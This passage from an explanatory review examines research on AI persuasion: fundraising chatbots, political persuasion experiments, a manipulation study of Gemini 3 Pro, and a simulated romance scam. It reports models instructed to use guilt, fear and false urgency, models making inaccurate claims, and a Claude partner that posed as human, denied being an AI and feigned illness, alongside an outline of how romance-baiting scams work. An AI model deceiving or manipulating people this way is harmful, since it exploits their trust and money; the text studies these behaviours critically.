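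Bucknell University alone raised over $250,000. Givzey's founder attributed this to the strong donors the university had assigned to the avatar. William & Mary started with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much. Some of the donors would probably have given anyway, so the $2 million doesn't show how much the avatars added. Researchers at the University of Bern plan to measure actual donations in response to human and machine requests in *Donations in the digital age*, a controlled online experiment due to end in February 2027.

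## Emotional and factual arguments in large persuasion experiments

Many of the charity experiments were too small to measure subtle effects of wording. In far larger studies of political persuasion, language models changed more opinions when they argued with facts than when they told stories or appealed to moral values. But when researchers counted petition signatures instead of changes in opinion, facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies, and emotional appeals worked at least as well as facts.

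### What models write when told to be emotional

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, compared the wording of 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, all released by 2024. They asked each model to change someone's mind about a controversial subject, such as the death penalty or climate change. They requested emotional arguments in one prompt and rational arguments in another, and left the choice to the model in a baseline prompt. They analyzed the responses with LIWC, a program that counts words by category.

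The emotional prompt produced more emotional words, including words about anxiety and sadness. It also produced more words that LIWC counts as signs of thinking, such as words for insight, certainty or doubt. The researchers called this a paradox and suggested that emotional prompts can lead to more complex reasoning. A simpler explanation is that personal pleas use many such words. "You know they would never ask for help" contains three of them ("know", "would" and "never") but no argument.

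With the baseline prompt, the models wrote more like they did with the rational prompt than with the emotional one. They used few emotional words overall, although most models used more angry words than with the emotional prompt. This comparison is flawed because only the emotional and rational prompts described the reader's gender and personality.

The same instruction had a stronger effect on some models than on others. When asked to be emotional, GPT-4o used about one word expressing sadness in every 300, while Llama 3 70B used one in 1,000. A charity that switches models without changing its prompt could get a noticeably sadder appeal.

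Four researchers also read 517 of the replies and looked for well-known persuasion tactics. The rational replies relied mostly on experts and on what other people think or do. The emotional ones more often relied on the reader's existing commitments or on likeability. A "rational" shelter appeal might therefore quote a housing expert rather than give better evidence.

Models can also sound sympathetic without being told to. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every reply contained an expression of trust, like the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were much less common in the human comments that had changed the poster's mind. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers thought the models' replies were more likely to succeed, but the original posters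 never saw those replies. *Mind What You Ask For* didn't test the effect on readers either.

### Facts, stories and values

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how different strategies changed people's opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, or joined a control group. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts.

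| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | At most +1.37 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most +1.37 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | At most +1.37 |
| Combined | Choose freely among all the strategies | At most +1.37 |
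| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values | Lower |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | Lower |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – |

Compared with the control group, the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points and the information prompt by 10.6. The best of the other six prompts, which included storytelling, moved opinions 1.37 points more than the basic prompt did, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than information.

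None of the eight prompts asked the model to express or arouse a feeling. The storytelling prompt came closest, but a story can be unemotional, and the shelter appeal arouses guilt without telling much of a story. The experiments therefore show that facts changed more political opinions than stories did, but not that facts work better than emotion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attributed the result to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims on average with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The claims may have given people reasons to agree, as in the central route of Petty and Cacioppo's model, or a long list of them may have looked impressive.

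This evidence is partly correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. The information prompt could also have made the models sound more expert. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* comes closer to testing the explanation. One of its experiments limited models to replies as short and slow as those of elite competitive debaters. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models changed opinions by 4.2 points less. With these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI.

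But the shorter replies also made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points out of 100, and enjoy the conversation less. Ratings of argument strength fell more, by 11.8 points, so the loss of facts probably mattered most but may not explain the whole difference. In the same research, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

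In the opinion experiments, tailoring the conversation to the participant added only 0.43 points, which fits the inconsistent benefits that Caffier and colleagues found from tailoring charity posts. Conversations also changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. This may help explain why a model did far better than professional fundraisers in conversation, while AI-written letters raised no more than human ones.

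### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used another AI model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample, and their ratings closely matched the model's. Accuracy fell sharply when the most persuasive models were told to supply as much information as possible.

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
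|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

These models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

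False claims may persuade as well as true ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. People also hardly noticed the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the published version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. A charity that asks a chatbot to give donors plenty of facts would need to check them, because few donors would notice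 if the chatbot said a £15 bed costs £10.

### Models against people paid to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to compare a model with human persuaders, which the opinion experiments did not do. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

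| Persuader's aim | Participants who followed Claude | Participants who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These participants lost money when they followed bad advice, which doesn't happen when someone changes a political opinion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The figure fell to 62.4% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did.

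Liu and colleagues used software to score how positive or negative the persuaders' words were. Participants were more likely to follow persuaders who wrote more positively (p = 0.018), but Claude's messages were no more positive than people's, so positive wording can't explain why Claude did better. Liu and colleagues concluded more broadly that emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion, which their analysis doesn't support.

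The link also doesn't show that positive wording persuades, because a persuader may write more cheerfully to someone who is already agreeing. The score measures only how positive or negative the words are, so it can't distinguish grief from guilt or anger. Researchers would have to vary these emotions in an experiment to find out whether any of them makes people comply.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used longer sentences, harder vocabulary and more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely". When the researchers analysed length, positive wording and three measures of confidence together, only the words of certainty significantly helped to explain Claude's lead, accounting for about 1.4 of the nearly 8 percentage points.

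Even that explanation is doubtful. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive overall than the people in the first experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that models changed more opinions than people did while using fewer of these words.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly one point with each question. After participants had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, the share who followed it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. False statements therefore seem riskier for a model when the other person knows enough to catch them, and people discussing politics apparently knew too little to do so.

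Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined the quiz result with six other studies, for a total of 17,422 participants. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive, with a standardised difference of 0.02. But results varied widely between studies, and the researchers estimated that about 76% of this variation reflected real differences rather than chance.

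The average is also out of date, because five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the search for studies ended in May 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, newer models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The five GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparisons all used single messages, while every conversation in the meta-analysis used GPT-4 or a version of Claude, so the meta-analysis can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of a conversation. Only the quiz comparison measured behaviour, and none of the 12 involved a donation.

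### From changed opinions to signatures and money

The best way to change an opinion may well differ from the best way to raise money. Someone who opposes a policy may need new facts before they agree with it. Most readers of the shelter appeal already believe that homeless families shouldn't have to sleep outside, but they still need a reason to give £10 now.

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how emotion and information affected people's actions. In the second experiment, 9,950 people in the UK talked to a model about a cause or, in the control group, about an unrelated subject, and could then sign a real petition. The emotional prompt told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice.

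| What the model had to do | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Have the person imagine regretting not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
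| Explain what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The emotional prompt therefore beat facts about the issue by at most 4.4 points. With about 1,000 people per prompt, the margin of error for a difference between two prompts is up to about 4 points, so even an advantage that large would be barely distinguishable from chance. The combined prompt did best, but it let the model mix emotion with everything else, so its success doesn't show what emotion contributed.

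Changes in opinion poorly predicted changes in action. The strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A model could therefore persuade many people to sign while hardly changing their opinion of the petition. The correlations between the two outcomes were also weak, but they were too imprecise to be conclusive on their own.

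The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A charity writing to past donors is addressing people who already support its cause, so it may gain more by making the next step easy than by proving that homelessness is a serious problem.

In the first petition experiment, with 8,000 people, talking to a model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points but raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by only 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus that participants could give away. The model that competed with professional fundraisers raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus. That model was newer, but it also asked people to donate, whereas the earlier models had asked them to sign. Persuading someone to support a cause in one way may do little to make them support it in another.

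The donation experiment also shows why "information" is too broad a category. Its prompt called for facts about what a gift achieves, such as "£10 pays for one bed for one night" in the shelter appeal. Facts about the issue, the kind of information that produced the fewest signatures, would instead include the number of families who applied to the shelter. Participants rated the model above the fundraisers by 10.3 points out of 100 for explaining the impact of a gift and by 15 points, its largest lead, for helping them plan how to act. The experiment used no other fundraising prompt, so an emotional one might have raised more or less.

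Ordinary donation conversations are only weak evidence about which strategy to choose. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter* used language models to label 41 strategies in 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. The broad categories of strategy were weak predictors of who donated. Attempts to induce guilt were associated with less giving, but the strategies were not randomly assigned, and some persuaders may have tried guilt only after the other person had started to refuse.

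## Guilt, fear and money in Google DeepMind's manipulation study

A much larger study from Google DeepMind also linked guilt to less success. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where a language model appealed to guilt or fear. Here too, nobody assigned those appeals at random, because the model chose when to make them. The researchers did randomise whether they instructed the model to manipulate people. In conversations about public policy, that instruction more than tripled the model's use of manipulative tactics. It did not clearly lead more people to give up or stake money in any of the three subjects they studied.

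### Cards, a hidden goal and an instruction to manipulate

The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards, while the rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

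The cards were one-sided too. To steer someone towards the safer of two investment funds, for example, the researchers showed them three arguments for it and three against the riskier one.

Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive the participant or make up information. The other also received instructions to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. A charity could set up a similar contrast by telling one chatbot to get £10 from each donor for the shelter, and another to get the £10 by making donors feel guilty.

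No participant talked to a model that simply helped them decide. Any difference between the effects of the model and the cards could therefore come from the conversation itself, since people could ask about whatever was bothering them. Comparing the two versions of the model gives better evidence about manipulation, although their instructions differed on honesty as well as tactics.

### Giving up or staking a bonus

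In the policy experiments, participants could donate part of their guaranteed bonus to an advocacy organisation. In the health experiments, they could give up between 20% and 100% of a bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement they preferred.

In the finance part of the study, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safer fund and a riskier one. They then received a small bonus ($1 in the US), which they could keep or stake on the split they had chosen. The stake would supposedly double, stay the same or halve, depending on how that split would have performed in the past. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

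The table gives the share of people who gave up or staked any money. The odds ratios compare each version of the model with the cards, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Odds ratio | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated (policy) | 12.1% | 14.6% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 14.7% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Staked the extra bonus (finance) | 52.1% | 59.9% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 62.3% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
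| Paid for a supplement trial (health) | 9.7% | 9.9% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 11.0% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Only the finance results were statistically significant. More people staked money after talking to either version of the model than after reading the cards.

Staking the bonus wasn't necessarily a mistake, however. A gain would add $1 and a loss would cost 50 cents, so the bet was favourable as long as a loss was less than twice as likely as a gain. The model's goal was to promote one of the two funds, but people could stake the bonus whichever fund they preferred. Perhaps the conversation made them more confident in their choice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people could explore the technical details further by chatting than with the cards.

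In the policy experiments, the conversations changed opinions but had no clear effect on donations. Among people who initially opposed the position that the model or the cards promoted, 49% switched sides after talking to the manipulative version, 46% after the goal-only version and 31% after the cards. The share who agreed to sign a petition was 40%, 39% and 34%, respectively. Donations were about 2.5 percentage points higher with either version of the model than with the cards, but the difference was not significant.

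Donations may have been higher with the model than with the cards. The two versions of the model raised almost identical support, and their combined figure was 14.6%, against 12.1% for the cards. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, before correcting for the number of tests.

Part of that gap could come from people switching sides. Participants could donate only to an organisation that matched their own final opinion, and a donation counted in the study's measure only if the organisation also matched the model's goal. If everyone who began on the promoted side stayed there, about 77% of those who talked to the manipulative version ended up on that side, compared with 69% of those who read the cards. That difference alone would account for roughly half of the gap.

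These figures also leave out the amounts. An American who gave up 30 cents of the $3 bonus counts the same as one who gave up all of it.

### What the instruction to manipulate added

If manipulative tactics make people pay, the version instructed to use them should have done better than the goal-only version. In finance it was ahead by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. It was ahead by 1.1 points in health and 0.1 in policy. Combining the three comparisons, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an advantage of about 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.7. An increase of 2 points would also fit the data, and would matter to a fraudster who contacts thousands of people.

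The instruction had a clearer effect on beliefs. In finance, 49% of the people who already leaned towards the promoted fund moved at least halfway from their starting point to full commitment, compared with 42% for the goal-only version. In health, 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement changed their preference, compared with 41% for the goal-only version.

But the health result may have little to do with manipulation. Participants rated the goal-only model 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge when it discussed supplements, compared with 4.3 when it discussed policy, and they found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions. The version with instructions to manipulate scored 3.3 for knowledge, so the extra instructions may have given it more to say.

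The cards were also unusually effective in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. The cards changed the preference of 46% of people who had favoured the other supplement, more than the goal-only model did. A low odds ratio in health may therefore reflect effective cards as well as a weak model.

### How an AI judge counted the cues

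The researchers looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- attacks on an out-group, which they call "othering and maligning"
- doubt about the people and institutions around the participant
- doubt about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Grief, hope and affection are not on the list, so the counts measure pressure rather than emotional language in general. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. An appeal to guilt can concern something the person has failed to do, so the shelter appeal that induces guilt might well qualify, though the one that expresses grief probably wouldn't.

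A second language model, given a few examples in its prompt, labelled the cues in every reply. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the goal-only version. Fear, guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common cues.

Rates per reply understate how many people encounter a cue. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five replies would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one at the higher rate and a 37% chance at the lower rate. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but many people in the goal-only group must still have encountered one.

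The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples that professors of persuasion and related subjects had labelled. The researchers then tested it on harder cases, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and compared its answers with those of two people working from written definitions. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%. When it marked a cue as present, people agreed 69.9% of the time.

Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.15, and their agreement with the laypeople was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues counted this in the judge's favour, but 0.15 is hardly better than chance. Whether a borderline reply counts as manipulative seems to depend heavily on who reads it.

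Simulated conversations, in which another language model played the participant, suggest that the judge rarely mistook ordinary help for manipulation. When the researchers told Gemini simply to help the participant reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies. The judge flagged 22.3% when Gemini had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate. A charity or company that gives a chatbot only a persuasive goal may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

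### Why guilt and fear went with less persuasion

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model had appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it had attacked an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. None of the cues was significantly associated with signing the petition or donating.

People may resist an appeal when they feel pressured, as Brehm's theory of reactance predicts. But the same pattern would appear if guilt had no effect and the model used it mostly on people who were already resisting.

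| | People | Model uses guilt on | Change their minds, with or without guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the argument | 100 | 10 | 60% |
| Resistant | 100 | 40 | 20% |

Of the 50 people who encounter guilt, 14 (6 open and 8 resistant) change their minds, or 28%. Of the other 150, 66 (54 open and 12 resistant) do, or 44%. Guilt appears to lower the model's success rate by 16 percentage points, although it has no effect on anyone.

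The positive associations could be misleading in a similar way. Blaming an out-group may be easier in arguments about some policies than others, and opinions on those policies may happen to be easier to change.

The random assignment avoids this problem, and there is little sign in its results that the cues helped or hurt overall. The instruction greatly increased the number of cues in the policy conversations, but opinions, petitions and donations hardly differed between the two versions. Guilt could still have put some people off while attacks on an out-group won others over, leaving the average unchanged.

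The comparison could also have missed a real effect on donations. If the 84% and 37% above are about right, the instruction exposed another 47% of people to at least one cue. If that exposure raised a person's chance of donating by 5 percentage points, the donation rate would differ by only about 2.4 points between the versions, which is less than the 2.8-point margin of error.

In a cleaner test, researchers would choose the tactic instead of the model. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) used this design with 120 people, who each completed 12 tasks. The researchers decided when a participant saw a manipulative reply, how strong it was and when a neutral reply with similar content replaced it. One type of manipulative reply used fear, scarcity or time pressure, so even this design can't separate the effect of fear from that of urgency. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional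 online communities, and all had used chatbots before.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative cues the model's propensity, and its success in changing beliefs or behaviour its efficacy. A high score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other. In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative cues over three times as often when it was instructed to manipulate as when it was given only a goal, but it was about as effective in both cases.

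Confusing a model's attempts to manipulate people with its success at doing so can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, even on subjects such as radicalisation, while the latest GPT and Claude models almost always refused. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers success rather than attempts, reported no significant improvement over earlier models and a result below the company's alert threshold. These findings are compatible because a model may readily comply with requests to manipulate people without being any better at it than older models.

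Even a model's propensity to manipulate may vary by task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the models that manipulated most in one task did not consistently manipulate most in others. The 8.8% rate comes from arguments about public policy, and the same model might use guilt at a different rate when it asks for a donation.

### Differences between countries

The results differed between countries for all four outcomes in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12, including all three monetary tasks.

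Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became more convinced of the view they already held. This doesn't show that Indians are easier to manipulate, because each country's figures combine people who talked to a model with people who only read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to commit money in either case. The relevant test would be whether talking to a model instead of reading cards made a bigger difference in India than elsewhere.

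The tasks also differed by country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while British participants discussed high-speed rail and tax on private schools. The bonus that participants could donate was $3, £3 or ₹180, amounts that differ in value. For the investment task, the paper lists the Indian bonus as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another.

### From a small bonus to a fraud victim's savings

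King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, that behaviour in the laboratory does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". The study could overstate the real-world effect, because people may stake $1 on a whim but refuse to transfer their savings. It could also understate the effect, because scams in Langenderfer and Shimp's account depend on strong desire or fear, and a dollar is unlikely to arouse much of either.

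The policy experiments also involved a different fear from the one used in bank fraud. The model might exaggerate what would happen if the government cut a subsidy, whereas a caller pretending to be from the victim's bank says that someone is emptying their account right now. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance conversations, so the study can't show whether fear made anyone more willing to risk money there.

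Some conditions made the model's task easier than a fraudster's. Participants in the policy experiments could not leave their browser window, for example, so they couldn't discover that the organisation asking for money didn't exist. They also believed they were taking part in a legitimate study or testing a new product.

Other conditions made the AI's task harder. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it had only one conversation to persuade them. In romance-baiting, a scam that leads from affection to a fake investment, the victim may trust the scammer for weeks before money comes up.

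## A week-long experiment on trust in a simulated romance scam

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues simulated a week of romance-baiting. Experiments with a single message or conversation can't test how well this kind of scam works. Participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one, and more of them installed an app when the AI asked than when the human did. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in installations could be. The experiment also can't show whether emotional language caused either difference.

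### Hook, line and sinker

Romance-baiting is also called pig butchering, a term that many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

In the first stage, fraudsters contact large numbers of people, for example through dating profiles or texts that seem to have reached the wrong number. They ask about work, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

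In the second stage, scammers text the remaining targets every day for weeks or months. They tell invented stories about themselves, remind the target to eat and sleep, and describe a future together. They usually pose as wealthy and bring up investing only gradually. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) draws on 83 real scam conversations, which averaged about 638 messages each.

In the third stage, a more senior fraudster usually takes over and steers the victim to a fake investment platform. The platform shows invented profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little money at first, which makes it look genuine. The fraudster then presses for larger and more urgent payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the rest, the fraudsters demand fees or freeze the account.

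The warmth in the second stage builds over weeks of daily messages, until the victim thinks of the person asking for money as a friend or partner. The grieving shelter appeal, by contrast, has to move a stranger within a few lines. CREST's *Eliciting information online* describes relationships formed online as vulnerable to "hyperpersonal" patterns, in which closeness and trust develop unusually fast.

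With sustained warmth, a fraudster can also turn a victim's doubts to their advantage. One victim, who had long refused to invest, told the researchers that the fraudster praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and then suggested a smaller step. A stranger's donation appeal offers no chance to respond to a refusal in this way.

### Seven days with two partners

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. The 22 who finished (14 women and 8 men, from 12 countries) believed both of their WhatsApp partners were people.

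Both partners followed a plan based on fraudsters' methods, but with different life stories and topics. The AI partner, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, posed as a professional in their early thirties and denied being an AI when participants asked. It also sought sympathy, for example by pretending to be ill. Despite the paper's title, the conversations were friendly and never romantic, so the experiment tested trust between new friends.

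After the week, participants rated each partner on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale | What it asks about | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Confiding in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling connected and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
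| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

Here d is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It isn't directly comparable with the d for two separate groups. (The paper labels these figures r, but they fit this version of d and not r.)

The AI averaged 3.78 overall and the human 3.31, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a WIRED report (Greenberg, 2026). The averages and the effect size imply a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.80 points for the AI's lead. The AI scored higher on each of the four scales, so the weaker results for reliability and online trust may only reflect the small sample.

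Participants' comments fit the scores for emotional trust. One participant called the AI partner a very good listener and wrote that "it made me feel heard and understood". Another found the conversations "almost addictive". A third briefly suspected that the partner was an AI because the replies were so caring, but accepted the excuse that the partner was typing between work projects.

Participants also sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but those percentages work out to between 2.3 and four times as many. These counts don't measure affection alone, since a partner who writes more often will usually get more replies.

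Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out during the week that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. The question was also easier than the one participants faced during the week, because they only had to choose the more machine-like of two partners.

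Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after both partners had asked them to install an app, so the requests may have changed how much they trusted each partner.

### Why the compliance result depends on who complied with whom

About 10 of the 22 participants complied with the AI (46%) and about 4 with the human (18%). Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate "significantly higher", but they report no test of this difference. They also don't report how many people installed both apps, which such a test would require.

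Because every participant met both partners, the right test uses only the people who complied with one partner and refused the other. People who installed both apps, or neither, don't show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of the remaining people would be as likely to have complied with the AI as with the human.

The AI's total was six higher, so six more people must have complied only with the AI than only with the human. That leaves five possibilities.

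| Installed both | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

For the 6–0 split, the p-value is the chance that six coins all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. For the 8–2 split, it is the chance that ten coins divide at least that unevenly. Of the 1,024 possible results, 56 have two heads or fewer and 56 have two tails or fewer, so p = 112/1,024, or about 0.11.

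Only the 6–0 split reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and that split is possible only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Even then, if one fewer participant had installed only the AI's app, the split would be 5–0 and the p-value 0.06.

If complying with one partner were independent of complying with the other, the most likely split would be 8–2, with about two people installing both apps. Some people install new apps more readily than others, which would increase the overlap and lower the p-value. But someone who had just installed one app might have refused a second on the same day.

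The AI partner may still have been more persuasive. The observed gap in compliance is large, and the AI's lead in trust makes a real difference more plausible. Publishing the split would settle the statistical question.

### Withdrawals, amateur scammers and two different apps

Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 10 withdrew. The paper attributes this in one place to reasons unrelated to the study and in another to a lack of time or interest. Those who lost interest may have found their partners dull, which would mean that those who stayed were unusually keen on at least one partner. If all 10 would have refused both requests, the compliance rates would fall to 31% for the AI and 12.5% for the human, but the p-values in the table would stay the same. If instead four of them would have installed only the human's app and the other six neither app, the totals would be 10 for the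 AI and 8 for the human.

The human partners came from a researcher's university, received six hours of training and chatted with participants as part of their normal work. The researchers acknowledge that real fraudsters, who have months of practice and often face violence if they miss their targets, would probably do better. The AI's lead over a professional fraudster could therefore be much smaller, or the fraudster could outperform the AI.

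The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the AI partner recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped develop. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Trying it was also a favour to the partner, unlike playing the game, and this could have raised compliance with the AI's request even if both partners had been equally likeable.

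The researchers told Greenberg that they used different requests because participants might have become suspicious if both partners had asked for the same thing. They could have avoided suspicion and still made a fair comparison by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

Both rates are also hard to apply to fraud because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Unlike fraud victims, participants were dealing with a university study, so they had good reason to think that any app the partners recommended was safe.

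Participants also didn't have to pay anything. Individual victims in the news coverage collected by *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) lost an average of $537,770. News reports probably overrepresent the largest losses, but even a typical loss would be far more serious than installing a free app.

### How later accounts overstated the result

About 10 of 22 volunteers installed a productivity app for an AI partner, and about 4 installed a game for a trained member of university staff. Several accounts wrongly described this as a comparison between AI and criminals.

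*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) called the human partner a "human scammer". Greenberg mentioned that the requests differed, but wrote that the researchers had described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. That description doesn't match the paper, which reports six hours of training.

The paper's wording may have contributed to the confusion. Its abstract compares the AI with "human operators", and the text also uses "operators" for workers in real scam compounds. Another paper, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), cites the result as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at gaining trust and compliance over time.

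Gaetano (2026) wrote in the Accounting Today article *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* that bots got people to install a "sketchy app" more often than "humans trying the same thing". The apps were harmless, and the bots and humans asked people to install different ones. Bots were 2.5 times more effective according to the web version of the headline, which is roughly 46 divided by 18. That ratio is very unstable because there were so few participants. If one person had installed only the human's app instead of only the AI's, it would have been 9 to 5, or 1.8.

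The AI models have also changed since the experiment in early 2025. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) found that the safety features of the most advanced models now resist attempts to run romance scams, although fraudsters could still misuse some medium-sized open models.

### What the AI partner did better

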